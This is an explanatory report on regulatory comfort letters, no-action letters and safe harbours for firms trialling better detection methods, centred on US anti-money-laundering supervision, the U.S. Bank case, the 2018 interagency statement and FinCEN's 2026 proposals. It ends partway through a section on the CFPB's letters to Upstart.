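# Regulatory comfort letters and safe harbours for trialling new safety techniques

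## What is a regulatory comfort letter, and why would a firm need one to try a safer method?

A regulatory comfort letter is a letter in which a regulator tells a firm that it sees no reason to act against it, based on the facts the firm has described. The letter is usually not binding. Regulators make similar promises in other forms, from joint public statements to formal orders, and legislatures write some into statutes. In this report, an "assurance" is any official promise that a firm will not be penalised for a stated activity. Most assurances concern business plans of uncertain legality, but a smaller number concern safety, where a firm wants to try a better way of detecting some danger and worries that the trial itself will get it into trouble. Banks that search for money laundering are the best-documented example. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose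 AI models, face a similar problem when they test new safety techniques.

The name comes from European competition law. When firms notified the European Commission of an agreement, it often replied with a comfort letter. Sõnaveeb's *comfort letter* entry, in an Estonian terminology database, defines this as an informal letter, normally without reasons, confirming that the Commission saw no grounds for action. The US Environmental Protection Agency took up the term in the 1990s for letters that tell a prospective buyer of contaminated land what the agency knows about the site and whether it plans to act there. Accountants also write "comfort letters" to the banks that underwrite a share or bond issue, but these concern the financial figures in the prospectus and are unrelated to enforcement.

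### How a better detector makes evidence

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when something looks like crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Large banks first screen transactions with software that raises an alert when a rule is met, such as cash deposits crossing a threshold. An investigator then either closes the alert or files a report, but nobody sees the suspicious activity that the rules miss.

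Suppose the bank now runs a better detector over the same transactions, and it flags customers whom the old rules missed. Each finding is useful to the police, but it may also reveal a report that the bank should have filed months or years ago, so the bank has paid to produce a list of its own possible violations. A miss does not prove a violation. FinCEN (2026) accepts, in the preamble to a proposed rule on bank programmes, that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. A lot depends on what the bank does with the list.

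U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, had about 30 investigators and capped the number of alerts to match their capacity. From 2007 it also ran "below-threshold" tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of activity just under the cut-off as if it had triggered an alert. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that half of the transactions they had reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gave a range of more than 25 percent to as much as 80 percent in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Some employees asked for lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

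In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice cited the tests as evidence, arguing in its court filing that certain employees had understood "through internal testing" that the bank was missing large numbers of suspicious transactions. What staff knew matters because a bank violates the Act "willfully", for the purposes of a civil penalty, if it shows reckless disregard or willful blindness. A bank with such test results on file can hardly claim it didn't know. U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, agreed to pay $528 million to settle the criminal case, and the bank paid a further $70 million to FinCEN. FinCEN later penalised one of the bank's officials, Michael LaFontaine, personally.

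The authorities punished the bank for setting alert limits by headcount, ignoring what the tests found and hiding the caps from its examiner, not for testing. If it had hired more people in 2010, the same tests would probably have counted in its favour. Testing nothing would not have been safe either, because its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had been asking since 2008 for a proper validation of the monitoring software. Still, a cautious lawyer could conclude from the file that a test is safe only for a bank with the money and the will to act on whatever it finds, and nobody knows before the trial how much money that will take.

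### Three fears

**The trial may fail.** The new system may miss things that the old one caught, and if the bank relies on it, somebody could launder money through the gap. Even a system that works better overall will usually miss some of those cases. In August 2025 the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, accepted in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that a new approach may not detect everything that banks historically considered suspicious. An examiner who measures the new system against the old one's output will count those cases as losses.

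A firm can limit this risk with a parallel run, in which both methods work on the same cases and the old one stays in force. The old method then serves as the baseline control, the existing safety measure that the firm must keep working during the trial. Running both methods doubles the work, and the Wolfsberg Group regards the parallel run as left over from less advanced testing environments, preferring tests on historical data. A bank may also build a system that works and then find that its examiner will not accept it. Greg Baer, who then led a trade association of large banks, raised this problem with Congress in 2018. According to Davis Polk's *Congress Shows Interest in Anti-Money Laundering Regulatory Reform*, he testified that banks hesitate to invest in machine learning because they do not know whether it will meet examiners' expectations.

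**The trial may expose past gaps.** This was U.S. Bank's problem. A parallel run helps protect against failure, but it makes this problem worse, because comparing the two systems' results on the same cases shows what the baseline control is missing. Testing on historical data shows what it missed in the past. These findings create legal exposure for the bank, even though WatersTechnology's *AML models face explainability challenges* counts identifying weaknesses in existing controls as an early success of machine learning pilots.

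A supervisor who learns of such weaknesses may want a look-back, a review of past cases to find what the earlier control missed. These reviews can be large. U.S. Bank's review covered only the six months before the bank began to fix its monitoring, but it produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. That is roughly 800 alerts for each investigator the bank employed in 2012.

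**The trial may raise what the authority expects afterwards.** Once a bank has shown that it can find twice as much suspicious activity, an examiner may reasonably ask why it doesn't do so every month. In a December 2009 memo, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should respond to the tests by working more alerts. The officer had read the regulators correctly. In its 2026 preamble, FinCEN says it would not consider an institution's programme reasonably designed if testing revealed that a type of customer was high-risk and the institution changed nothing. This seems sensible, but it means that a bank whose test reveals a risk is then obliged to act on it.

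Rising expectations are probably the hardest of these risks for a regulator to remove with a promise. It can forgive a failed experiment or an old gap, but it can hardly promise to keep accepting a method it now knows is inferior, except perhaps for a fixed time while the firm changes over.

It is much less clear how many trials these fears have stopped. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, says bank leaders used to hesitate partly because they feared failure and the exposure of past mistakes, but that neither should hold them back now. Most of the evidence that these fears matter comes from banks and their advisers. They may well be right, but a bank that only wanted lighter supervision would make much the same complaints.

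### Enforcement discretion

Most assurances rest on enforcement discretion, the freedom of an authority with limited staff to choose which breaches of the law it pursues. This freedom is wide in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency that may decline to act after a breach may also announce in advance that it expects to decline, and a comfort letter is legally little more than that announcement.

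A comfort letter does not change the law, so conduct that was unlawful stays unlawful. It describes the issuing agency's intentions, which the agency's next head may not share. It also does not bind other agencies or prosecutors. U.S. Bank had to settle with the OCC, FinCEN, the Federal Reserve and federal prosecutors over related failings. FinCEN points out in its 2026 proposal that it has delegated none of its enforcement authority to the bank supervisors, who bring cases under other statutes. A letter from the OCC alone would therefore not have stopped FinCEN from fining the bank or prosecutors from charging it.

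Firms usually ask for comfort because their planned conduct might break a rule. Trying out new monitoring software normally breaks none, so the bank instead needs a promise about how the authority will use the information the trial turns up, including information about earlier events. A letter that only approves of the trial is worth very little to the bank. A promise about "enforcement" does not necessarily cover supervisory criticism, which is an examiner's adverse finding short of a formal enforcement action. Such criticism can still oblige a bank to spend heavily on repairs.

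### The main instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | Who gives it | Whom it binds | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it stop private lawsuits or prosecutors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal comfort, including most comfort letters | An official or supervisory team | Nobody in law | Yes, at any time | No |
| Interagency statement | Several supervisors together, to all the firms they supervise | Nobody in law; the signatories' examiners normally follow it | Yes | No |
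| No-action letter | An agency or its staff, usually to a named firm | In practice the office that wrote it, on the facts described | Yes, usually for future conduct | No |
| Exceptive relief | An agency with legal power to grant exceptions | The agency, and others who enforce the same requirement | Yes, by a new order, normally for the future | Only for claims that depend on the lifted requirement |
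| Statutory safe harbour | The legislature | Agencies and courts, within its terms | Only by changing the statute | As far as its text reaches |

A regulator can informally encourage a safer method without promising any relief from enforcement. In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024), signed by its executive director for enforcement and anti-money-laundering, to every bank it authorises. The document described AI monitoring as more effective than conventional rules and offered banks technical guidance and feedback, partly through a sandbox (a programme in which a firm tests something for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and on agreed terms). It made no promise about enforcement, but it did ask banks with significant operations in the city for a board-approved feasibility study and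 implementation plan by the end of March 2025.

The European comfort letters were more specific, since each dealt with a particular agreement, but the courts gave them little force. In *Procureur De La Republique And Others v Bruno Giry* (1980), the European Court of Justice held that such a letter did not prevent a national court from reaching a different finding about the same agreement. The Commission could also reopen a procedure after sending a comfort letter, as it did in *Stork Amsterdam BV v Commission of the European Communities* (2000), where the Court of First Instance considered what reasons the Commission owed the parties for doing so.

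In an interagency statement, several supervisors say publicly how they will treat a practice. The model in bank monitoring is the joint statement on innovation that FinCEN and four banking agencies issued in December 2018. Such a statement suits a firm that answers to several authorities, and no firm has to apply for it or reveal its plans. However, it covers only the agencies that sign it, and agencies do not always act together. In April 2026, FinCEN and three bank supervisors proposed new programme rules without the Federal Reserve. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules only in July.

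Where regulators place a promise in a document also matters. In April 2026, FinCEN wrote that institutions that experiment responsibly will face no additional enforcement risk "solely" because they use innovative technologies. That statement is in the preamble, the explanatory part of a proposed rule. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, observes that many of the proposal's expectations on innovation are in the preamble, not the regulatory text, which makes their weight in supervision and enforcement less certain.

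A no-action letter is a promise to an individual firm. The agency states that it will not take enforcement action over specific planned conduct, or its staff state that they will not recommend it. The firm must describe the conduct beforehand, and the letter does not cover it if it then does something different. The letter does not bind prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

Exceptive relief is a formal order that releases a firm, or a whole class of firms, from a particular requirement, rather than a promise not to enforce it. A firm covered by the order cannot be in breach of that requirement while the order lasts. FinCEN has used such relief to exempt banks from identifying and verifying the owners of a corporate customer each time that customer opens a new account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed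 on 17 November 2026 to write this relief into its rules. Exceptive relief works well for a duty that a firm can name beforehand, but it is harder to draft for a trial because the firm does not yet know which failings it will uncover.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from a stated penalty or liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Agencies can write one into a regulation, but one written into statute is stronger because it can bind courts and private plaintiffs as well as the agency. A safe harbour covers only the liability it names. The Bank Secrecy Act, for example, has one that prevents customers from winning damages from a bank for reporting them in a suspicious activity report (SAR), but it expressly leaves government enforcement untouched. If a bank's new detector finds a two-year-old case, the bank can file a SAR without being liable to the customer for damages,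 but FinCEN can still penalise it for filing late.

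## What have US bank supervisors promised since 2018, and what did they hold back?

On 3 December 2018, five US agencies issued a joint statement telling banks that they could try new ways of finding money laundering without much fear of being punished for the attempt. The agencies were FinCEN, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. The statement, issued in the same year that U.S. Bank settled, addressed all three of the fears described above, but some more firmly than others, and small differences in wording matter a lot.

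Under FinCEN's rules, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions worth $5,000 or more involve criminal money, serve to evade the Bank Secrecy Act or have no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days from the date it first detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Examiners later read a sample of the files to check whether the bank's monitoring rules suit its customers, whether investigators keep up with the alerts and whether the reasons for closing alerts make sense.

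### The 2018 statement, clause by clause

The agencies wrote that pilot programmes "in and of themselves" should not expose a bank to supervisory criticism, even if they prove unsuccessful. This protection is broad, because criticism includes the minor findings that examiners make all the time. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and reads more like an instruction to examiners than a commitment to banks. The words "in and of themselves" also leave examiners free to criticise how a bank ran its pilot. For example, they could still criticise a bank that took investigators off ordinary alerts to staff the pilot, or that sent customer data to a careless vendor.

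The agencies said that pilots that expose gaps in a bank's existing programme "will not necessarily" lead to supervisory action. This is the weakest promise in the statement, though it addresses banks' most serious fear. The wording leaves room for action over some gaps, and the agencies did not say which. A bank learns only that action isn't automatic, which was probably already true.

The agencies also said that if a bank tests an AI-based monitoring system and finds suspicious activity that its existing processes would have missed, they "will not automatically assume" that those processes are deficient. They will assess the existing processes independently of the pilot's results.

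This clause is a real commitment because it stops examiners from judging the old system against the new one. They have to ask what they would have asked without the pilot, such as whether the bank chose its thresholds for good reasons and tested them. A decent old system can pass that test even though a better one now exists, but a bad one fails with or without a pilot, so the clause does little for a bank in U.S. Bank's position. It is also hard to follow in practice, because an examiner who has read a list of missed cases knows where to look, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the examiner would have looked there anyway.

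Supervisors said that implementing innovative approaches "will not" result in additional regulatory expectations. The wording is firm, but its scope is unclear. It presumably means that a bank with an advanced system doesn't face more requirements than other banks. It almost certainly doesn't allow a bank to do nothing about a new kind of laundering that it discovers through its system.

The agencies also promised not to penalise or criticise banks that keep a programme suited to their risks but choose not to innovate. The Federal Reserve repeated this in a covering letter to its regional banks, *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2018), and added that the agencies would not advocate any particular method or technology. The promise protects small banks from a standard that only large ones can afford. It is also firmer than the promise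 to banks whose trials find a gap, because it says "will not" rather than "will not necessarily".

Under the supervisors' statement, banks "must" continue to meet their obligations under the Bank Secrecy Act while they run a pilot. According to the Federal Reserve, the statement does not alter any existing legal or regulatory requirement. So a bank still has to monitor its customers, file its reports on time and keep its programme working. FinCEN offered to consider requests for exceptive relief to help banks test new technology, but only if the bank kept its overall programme effective.

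The agencies also used narrow terms for the consequences they were ruling out. The clauses about pilots mention "supervisory criticism" and "supervisory action" but not civil penalties. FinCEN signed the statement and would look bad if it fined a bank for a well-run pilot, but federal prosecutors did not sign it.

### An invented bank with 45 extra cases

Suppose a bank's old rules lead to 300 suspicious activity reports a month. In January it starts running a new machine learning system in parallel on the same transactions. That month, its investigators find 45 reportable cases that the old rules missed, but the new system misses 20 of the 300 that the old rules caught.

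The bank must file all 345 reports, because its duty to report depends on what it knows or suspects, not on which software raised the alert. For each of the 45 cases, the bank has 30 days to file once an investigator has the facts, and calling the exercise a pilot does not extend that deadline.

If one new alert in ten leads to a report, 45 reports mean about 450 extra alerts to investigate every month. A bank without the staff for this could run the new system on a tenth of its accounts, and would then expect four or five extra reports. It shouldn't switch the system on everywhere and leave the alerts unread, because it would then have a growing record of warnings that it received and ignored, which is roughly how U.S. Bank got into trouble.

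The old rules caught 300 of 345 known cases, or 87 percent. The true share is probably lower, since some cases will have escaped both systems. Under the 2018 statement, an examiner should not conclude from the missed 13 percent that the old rules are deficient. The examiner needs a reason that does not depend on the pilot.

Whether there is such a reason depends on what the 45 cases look like. If 30 of them involve one type of business customer, which the bank began to accept two years ago without writing any rule for it, an ordinary audit should have found this obvious gap in the old system. The examiner can criticise the gap, and the bank gains little from having found it in a pilot. The other 15 cases might be faint patterns across many accounts that no simple rule would catch. The examiner can learn very little from these about whether the old system was reasonable, and for them the promise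 of an independent assessment is worth having.

A look-back can still follow, because the agencies' phrase "will not necessarily" does not rule one out. If the new system would also have found 45 extra cases in each earlier month, a one-year look-back would produce about 540 late reports. A supervisor could more easily justify a review limited to the new customer type, but at 30 cases a month over two years, that would still produce about 720 reports.

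Part of this review happens even if nobody orders it. An investigator who opens one of the 45 cases reads the customer's history and will often find that the suspicious activity began long before January. The report then has to describe the earlier transactions too, so FinCEN can see that the bank missed them at the time. The bank may do better to review the new customer type voluntarily, before an examiner sets the scope.

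The agencies left it to the bank's management to judge when a new approach is developed enough to replace or supplement the existing one. They set no time limit and no pass mark. In the example, the new system finds 325 of the 345 known cases, against 300 for the old rules, so the bank would catch more crime by switching. But it would also miss 20 cases a month that the old rules catch. If one of them later turns out to involve a drug cartel, the bank will have to explain why it switched when it knew it would miss some cases. The sensible compromise is probably to keep the few old rules that catch most of the 20 cases and retire the others.

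Banks also worry about the checks they must complete before they rely on a new system. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued general guidance on how banks should validate their models. In a 2021 consultation, commenters raised concerns that supervisors might expect banks to apply this guidance to money laundering controls too. FinCEN has since written that it shares some of these concerns, because the guidance may be too burdensome and ill-suited to those controls. Without an agreed test for success, a cautious bank may keep paying for both its old and new systems for years.

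### From tolerating trials to crediting them

In 2018 the agencies promised, at most, to leave a bank alone. FinCEN now wants to give banks credit for innovation that works. JD Supra, a legal news service, told banks evaluating AI that a 2024 proposal would have put parts of the innovation guidance into formal rules, but FinCEN withdrew that proposal. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the replacement FinCEN proposed on 7 April, would cover the programmes of eleven types of financial institution, but its parts on supervision and enforcement would apply only to banks.

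Under the proposed text, FinCEN's director would have to consider how far a bank has advanced the government's priorities when deciding whether to act against it, or when reviewing another agency's plan to do so. The bank could show this through useful information for law enforcement, "proactive analytics" or other innovative activities "producing demonstrable outputs". The text mentions effective use of AI and of federated learning, in which several firms train a shared model without pooling their data. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reads effective use of AI as a mitigating factor.

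In 2018, the invented bank could at best hope that examiners would not hold the 45 extra reports against its old system. Under the proposal, the reports would also count in the bank's favour, because the director must consider this kind of output.

But this factor gives credit only for demonstrable outputs, so a bank that took a sensible risk on a pilot that found nothing would get no help from it. The bank would have to rely on the promise in the preamble that responsible experiments bring no additional risk of enforcement or significant supervisory action "solely" because of the technology. The agencies' 2018 document is less formal but in one respect more generous to failed pilots, because it covers supervisory criticism in general, which includes smaller findings.

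The proposal is also in some tension with the promise to banks that do not innovate. FinCEN does not propose to require any particular technology and accepts that new systems may not suit smaller institutions. The director would have to allow for a bank's size, complexity and risks. Still, if two similar large banks make the same mistake and only one of them uses AI well, that bank will have more to say in its defence. The other would not have been penalised for failing to innovate, but it might feel as if it had.

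FinCEN would set a higher threshold for acting against a bank that has properly established its programme, which means designing it properly. It would not penalise such a bank under the programme rule unless there was a "significant or systemic failure" to implement the programme in practice. The same threshold would apply to significant supervisory actions, which are written findings in which a supervisor identifies a deficiency and expects the bank to take significant or programme-wide steps to repair it. FinCEN's one-page summary of the changes (FinCEN, 2026) describes the threshold as limiting certain actions to "the most serious deficiencies". The wording in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is a little looser, and the agency "generally" would not act.

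This would help a bank whose trial reveals scattered errors, but it would help much less if the trial reveals something large. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions, a gap that a good parallel run might reveal. Another is a bank that consistently ignores warnings because it lacks the resources to deal with them. FinCEN expects such warnings to come from independent tests, internal reports, the bank's own staff and even an examiner's informal comments.

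The threshold would also not protect a bank whose programme is badly designed. FinCEN counts a bank as having this problem if it ignores a high-risk type of customer that its own tests have revealed. The invented bank could therefore lose its protection in February if it learned about the new business customers in January and did nothing. FinCEN doesn't say how quickly a bank would have to redesign its controls after such a finding.

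The threshold also would not cover the missing reports themselves. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that it applies to failings in a bank's programme, not to crimes or other violations such as failure to file suspicious activity reports. FinCEN could decide that the invented bank's programme was good enough and still pursue the bank over the 540 reports it should have filed last year. FinCEN would have to show that the bank had reason to suspect those customers at the time. Even so, this is a large exception for a bank considering a trial, since missed reports are what a trial mainly finds.

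A bank supervisor acting under authority from FinCEN would have to give FinCEN's director at least 30 days' written notice before taking a significant supervisory action. It would have to send the relevant parts of the draft and the examiners' working papers with the notice, and then consider the director's views. The supervisor could, at its sole discretion, shorten the notice period to deal with an unsafe practice.

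The notice period could matter more to banks than the list of factors. The 2018 statement depended on thousands of individual examiners, and a bank that felt an examiner had ignored it had no obvious way to involve FinCEN. Under the notice period, FinCEN, which is encouraging banks to experiment, would see a harsh finding before it became final. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the aim is to make FinCEN a "gatekeeper", according to Paul, Weiss. But FinCEN's director would have no veto, and state supervisors would not have to consult FinCEN. Covington thinks the requirement could limit adverse findings and slow examination reports, but that its practical effect may be narrower, partly because it does not cover examiners' informal comments.

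### The Federal Reserve and Congress

The Federal Reserve did not join the other agencies in April. Covington warned that banks supervised by the Federal Reserve might face more enforcement risk than those under the other agencies, though it thought the Federal Reserve would try to keep its approach consistent with theirs. On 7 July the Federal Reserve published its own proposal. According to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Reserve would also focus its supervision on significant or systemic failures and give less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. If all the proposals become final as written, a bank would face roughly the same threshold whichever federal agency supervised it.

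French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson, another Republican member of Congress, wrote to FinCEN's director on 9 June, the last day for comments, asking FinCEN to go further. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that regulators have too often held back the use of AI by discouraging it or by "requiring parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale".

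This complaint about parallel runs has some merit. A bank usually buys a new system partly to save money, and it saves nothing while it also has to run the old one. If supervisors never let it turn the old one off, the better system becomes a permanent extra cost. But without the parallel run, the invented bank would never have learned about the 20 cases its new system misses. The problem seems to be that nobody has said when a parallel run may end, and FinCEN's proposal doesn't settle this either. Hill and Davidson also put the cost of compliance across the sector at an estimated $59 billion a year, but that covers all compliance and is little guide to what trials cost.

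### Supporters and critics

The Financial Technology Association's comment letter to the agencies (FTA, 2026) broadly supported the proposal and particularly welcomed FinCEN's encouragement of AI and machine learning, but asked for further changes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that FinCEN is trying to manage the enforcement risk that banks have long perceived in AI. In April, Morrison Foerster (2026) described the proposal as replacing a largely technical model of compliance with one driven more by risk and effectiveness.

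It is less clear how much protection a bank would get from the innovation factor. The director must consider a bank's use of AI but may give it any weight, and may also consider "any other factor" that seems appropriate. A bank therefore could not rely on the innovation factor as it could on a safe harbour, which would protect it once it met stated conditions.

Several critics object that the new standard is vague. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warns that a test of whether a programme is "effective" may replace clearer benchmarks with a more subjective inquiry, which could widen regulators' discretion and complicate enforcement decisions made after the fact. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* (2026), a first reading for banks, suggests that FinCEN may be replacing box-ticking with something "softer, vaguer, and harder to pin down". A bank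 considering a trial cannot know beforehand whether an examiner will regard 45 missed cases a month as a systemic failure. FinCEN seems aware of the problem, since it asked the public whether the term needs clarification.

Covington adds that different regulators and administrations can apply the key terms differently. It expects examinations to lead to substantially less enforcement against banks in the near term, but the agencies would keep broad powers to return to a stricter approach. This may be the most serious criticism, because the evidence a trial produces can remain after the officials who encouraged the trial have left.

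Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) finds that many core elements of the proposal reflect existing law and supervisory expectations. That seems fair for most of the programme requirements, but less so for the enforcement threshold and the notice period. K2 Integrity argues that the rule should be judged by whether banks send better reports and law enforcement disrupts more crime, not by whether banks and examiners get along more easily. Most of these commentators advise the firms that the rule would cover, yet several have doubts about it.

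### What is in force now

None of the proposals had become a final rule by early December 2026. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), an online seminar announcement, still advised banks on how to prepare before a final rule arrived, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October. FinCEN's latest related step was its separate customer due diligence proposal of 17 November, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed. FinCEN has suggested that the programme rule take effect 12 months after it issues the final version, so the rule is unlikely to take effect before December 2027.

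The 2018 statement appears to still be in effect. The Federal Reserve's online copy carries no notice of withdrawal, and in April 2026 FinCEN cited the statement as "longstanding guidance" it was building on. A bank that starts a parallel run today therefore has to rely on the 2018 wording. Because the statement is only guidance, the agencies could generally withdraw it without the public consultation required to change a rule.

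## How does a no-action letter work, and whom does it bind?

The 2018 joint statement covers every bank in general terms. A bank that wants an answer about its own trial would normally ask for a no-action letter. US banks cannot currently get one from FinCEN. Other agencies have issued them for decades, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer lending law, issued its first letter in 2017 and has since changed its policy on them several times.

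### From request to revocation

Suppose the invented bank with the 45 extra cases asks for a no-action letter before starting its parallel run, and that its supervisor follows procedures like those of the SEC, CFTC and CFPB.

The bank first describes the trial: which accounts the new system will cover, how long it will run, who will investigate the alerts and what happens to the cases they find. Under the CFTC's Rule 140.99, a firm must certify that the material facts are true and complete, and must tell the staff if those facts change before it receives an answer. An agency can approve a narrow trial more easily, but the bank has less room to adjust the trial without losing the letter's protection.

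The agency next checks whether the application is complete. The time limit for a decision often starts only once the agency confirms that it is. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), which the agency has since withdrawn, it expected to decide requests to amend a letter within 30 days of telling the firm that its application was complete. An agency that keeps asking for more documents can take much longer without missing such a deadline.

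The next step is consultation. The CFPB planned to post each application online for 60 days of public comment, while protecting confidential business information. That would be awkward for a trial of anti-money-laundering techniques, because a bank that publicly explains what its current rules miss also informs launderers. The agency may also need to consult other regulators with power over the same conduct, which usually takes longer.

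The decision to issue a letter is discretionary. The CFPB intended to weigh the quality of the application, its enforcement priorities, the risk of litigation and its own resources, and it reserved the right to publish refusals with its reasons. A bank that is refused may be worse off than one that never applied, because its supervisor now has a written account of where the bank suspects its monitoring is weak.

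If the agency agrees, it sends and publishes the letter. The SEC and CFTC let a firm ask for a delay of up to 120 days before publication. The bank can then start its trial, but it has to keep the agency informed. The CFPB asked firms to report any material change in the facts and any sign that the product was not performing as they had expected.

The CFPB could also end the letter for poor performance, and might then give the firm six months to wind down. It promised not to punish the firm afterwards for what it had done under the letter, unless the firm had broken the terms and harmed consumers, or the CFPB had issued the letter unlawfully. A bank trialling a new detector cannot know beforehand how it will perform, so the bank could lose its letter if the results disappoint, but it would usually keep its protection for the work already done.

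### Who may rely on it

The SEC's letters normally come from its staff, not its commissioners. The CFTC's Rule 140.99 defines three kinds of letter, which differ in whom they bind and who may rely on them.

| Letter | What the staff provide | Whom it binds | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff no-action letter | A statement that they will not recommend enforcement | Nobody in law; the staff normally honour it | The firm that asked, on the facts it described; others read it as a guide at their own risk |
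| CFTC no-action letter | A statement that they will not recommend enforcement | Only the division that issued it | Only the firm or person it names |
| CFTC exemptive letter | Relief from a specific requirement, under power that the commissioners have delegated | The commissioners and all their staff | Only the firm or person it names |
| CFTC interpretative letter | Advice on what a rule means | Only the office that issued it | Others as well |

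In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. SEC* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the SEC's no-action letters do not bind the SEC, the parties or the courts. Firms still rely on them heavily, because if an agency sued a firm for following a letter from the agency's own staff, firms would soon stop asking for letters. This practical protection is probably strong while the same people run the agency.

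A no-action letter from one agency does not bind other authorities. The CFPB wrote in 2025 that a no-action letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" state governments, even when they enforce federal consumer law.

The CFTC's definition also covers only a proposed transaction or activity. A similar letter would cover the invented bank's parallel run, but not the 540 reports it perhaps should have filed last year. An agency might reasonably hesitate to add a promise about those reports before anyone knows what the missed cases are.

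### FinCEN's 2021 assessment

In section 6305 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress told FinCEN to consider no-action letters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* explains that a firm could have asked for a statement of whether FinCEN "or any relevant federal functional regulator" intended to act. These regulators supervise banks, credit unions, brokers and similar firms. Congress was therefore asking about a letter that would cover several agencies at once, which a bank would want.

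FinCEN had 180 days to complete the assessment and delivered its report on 28 June 2021. It had to consult the Attorney General, the functional regulators, state supervisors of banks and credit unions, and other federal agencies. It estimated that a simple request would take 90 to 120 days and a hard one more than a year.

A trial of a new monitoring system would probably be a hard case, since it is technical and several agencies have a stake in it. If the bank retrains its model every few months, it could receive an answer about a system it no longer runs. A simpler question would be whether a particular type of account falls under a particular rule, but few banks would need a letter on that to start a trial.

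FinCEN found no precedent for one regulator promising that another would not act. The bank regulators also had doubts about the process, which is understandable because they examine banks, have a duty to keep them sound, and have their own enforcement powers. If FinCEN could commit the bank regulators not to act, they would be responsible for failures they had no power to pursue.

FinCEN could avoid this problem by issuing the letter only on its own behalf. The letter would arrive sooner, but the OCC could still criticise the bank for the same trial. If every agency had to agree to the letter, it would protect the bank much more, but any one of them could delay it or insist on weaker wording. The CFPB faced the same problem in its 2025 policy and hoped to sign agreements with other regulators to coordinate their letters. Neither approach protects the bank from prosecution unless the Justice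 Department also agrees.

A firm can also abuse a letter, either by leaving out awkward facts to obtain it or by describing its plans honestly and then using the letter as cover for something riskier. FinCEN's report proposed that firms attest to their facts under penalty of perjury, that the agency be able to revoke a letter, and that it keep full records of each request. Attestation deals with omitted facts. Revocation and records help when a firm changes its conduct, but only if somebody notices the change, so the agency needs staff to follow up on letters as well as write them.

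FinCEN did not have those staff. It called a no-action process "a useful complement" to its existing forms of guidance and relief, and said it should plan a rule to create one, but that the timing would depend on its resources and competing priorities.

### The 2022 notice and what followed

In June 2022 FinCEN took the first formal step by issuing an advance notice that asked the public whether and how it should issue no-action letters. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the American Bankers Association's magazine, the questions covered FinCEN's jurisdiction, changes in circumstances, revocation, denial, confidentiality and consultation with other agencies. Him Das, then acting director, said a no-action process could "spur innovation" and make banks' programmes more effective. In *FinCEN's No-Action Letter Plan May Have Limited Impact*, the lawyers Galeazzi and Levitin (2022)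 doubted that FinCEN had the resources to run such a process well.

The notice drew 25 comments, fewer than the 37 that FinCEN received on a similar notice about antiquities dealers. The low number might mean that banks had little interest in the letters, though a single comment from a trade association can represent thousands of banks. FinCEN did not propose a rule, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the notice was withdrawn on 16 April 2025.

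FinCEN still has no process for issuing no-action letters, more than five years after it concluded that one would be useful. It has instead worked on the programme rule it proposed in April 2026, which would guide enforcement against all banks rather than answer them individually. A bank can still ask for exceptive relief, or for an administrative ruling on how the rules apply to an actual situation. Under FinCEN's regulations, such a ruling binds the agency, and other firms in a similar position may rely on it if FinCEN publishes it. But the ruling only settles what a rule means, so a bank can't use it to find out what FinCEN will do about missed reports.

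### Upstart and the model that kept changing

The CFPB's letters to Upstart, an online lending company, show what happens when an agency ties its promise to a system the firm wants to keep improving. Upstart's model sets loan amounts and interest rates for partner banks, using AI and data beyond the usual credit file, such as an applicant's education. Upstart was unsure how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, applied to its model, because a model can put a protected group at a disadvantage even without race or sex as an input.

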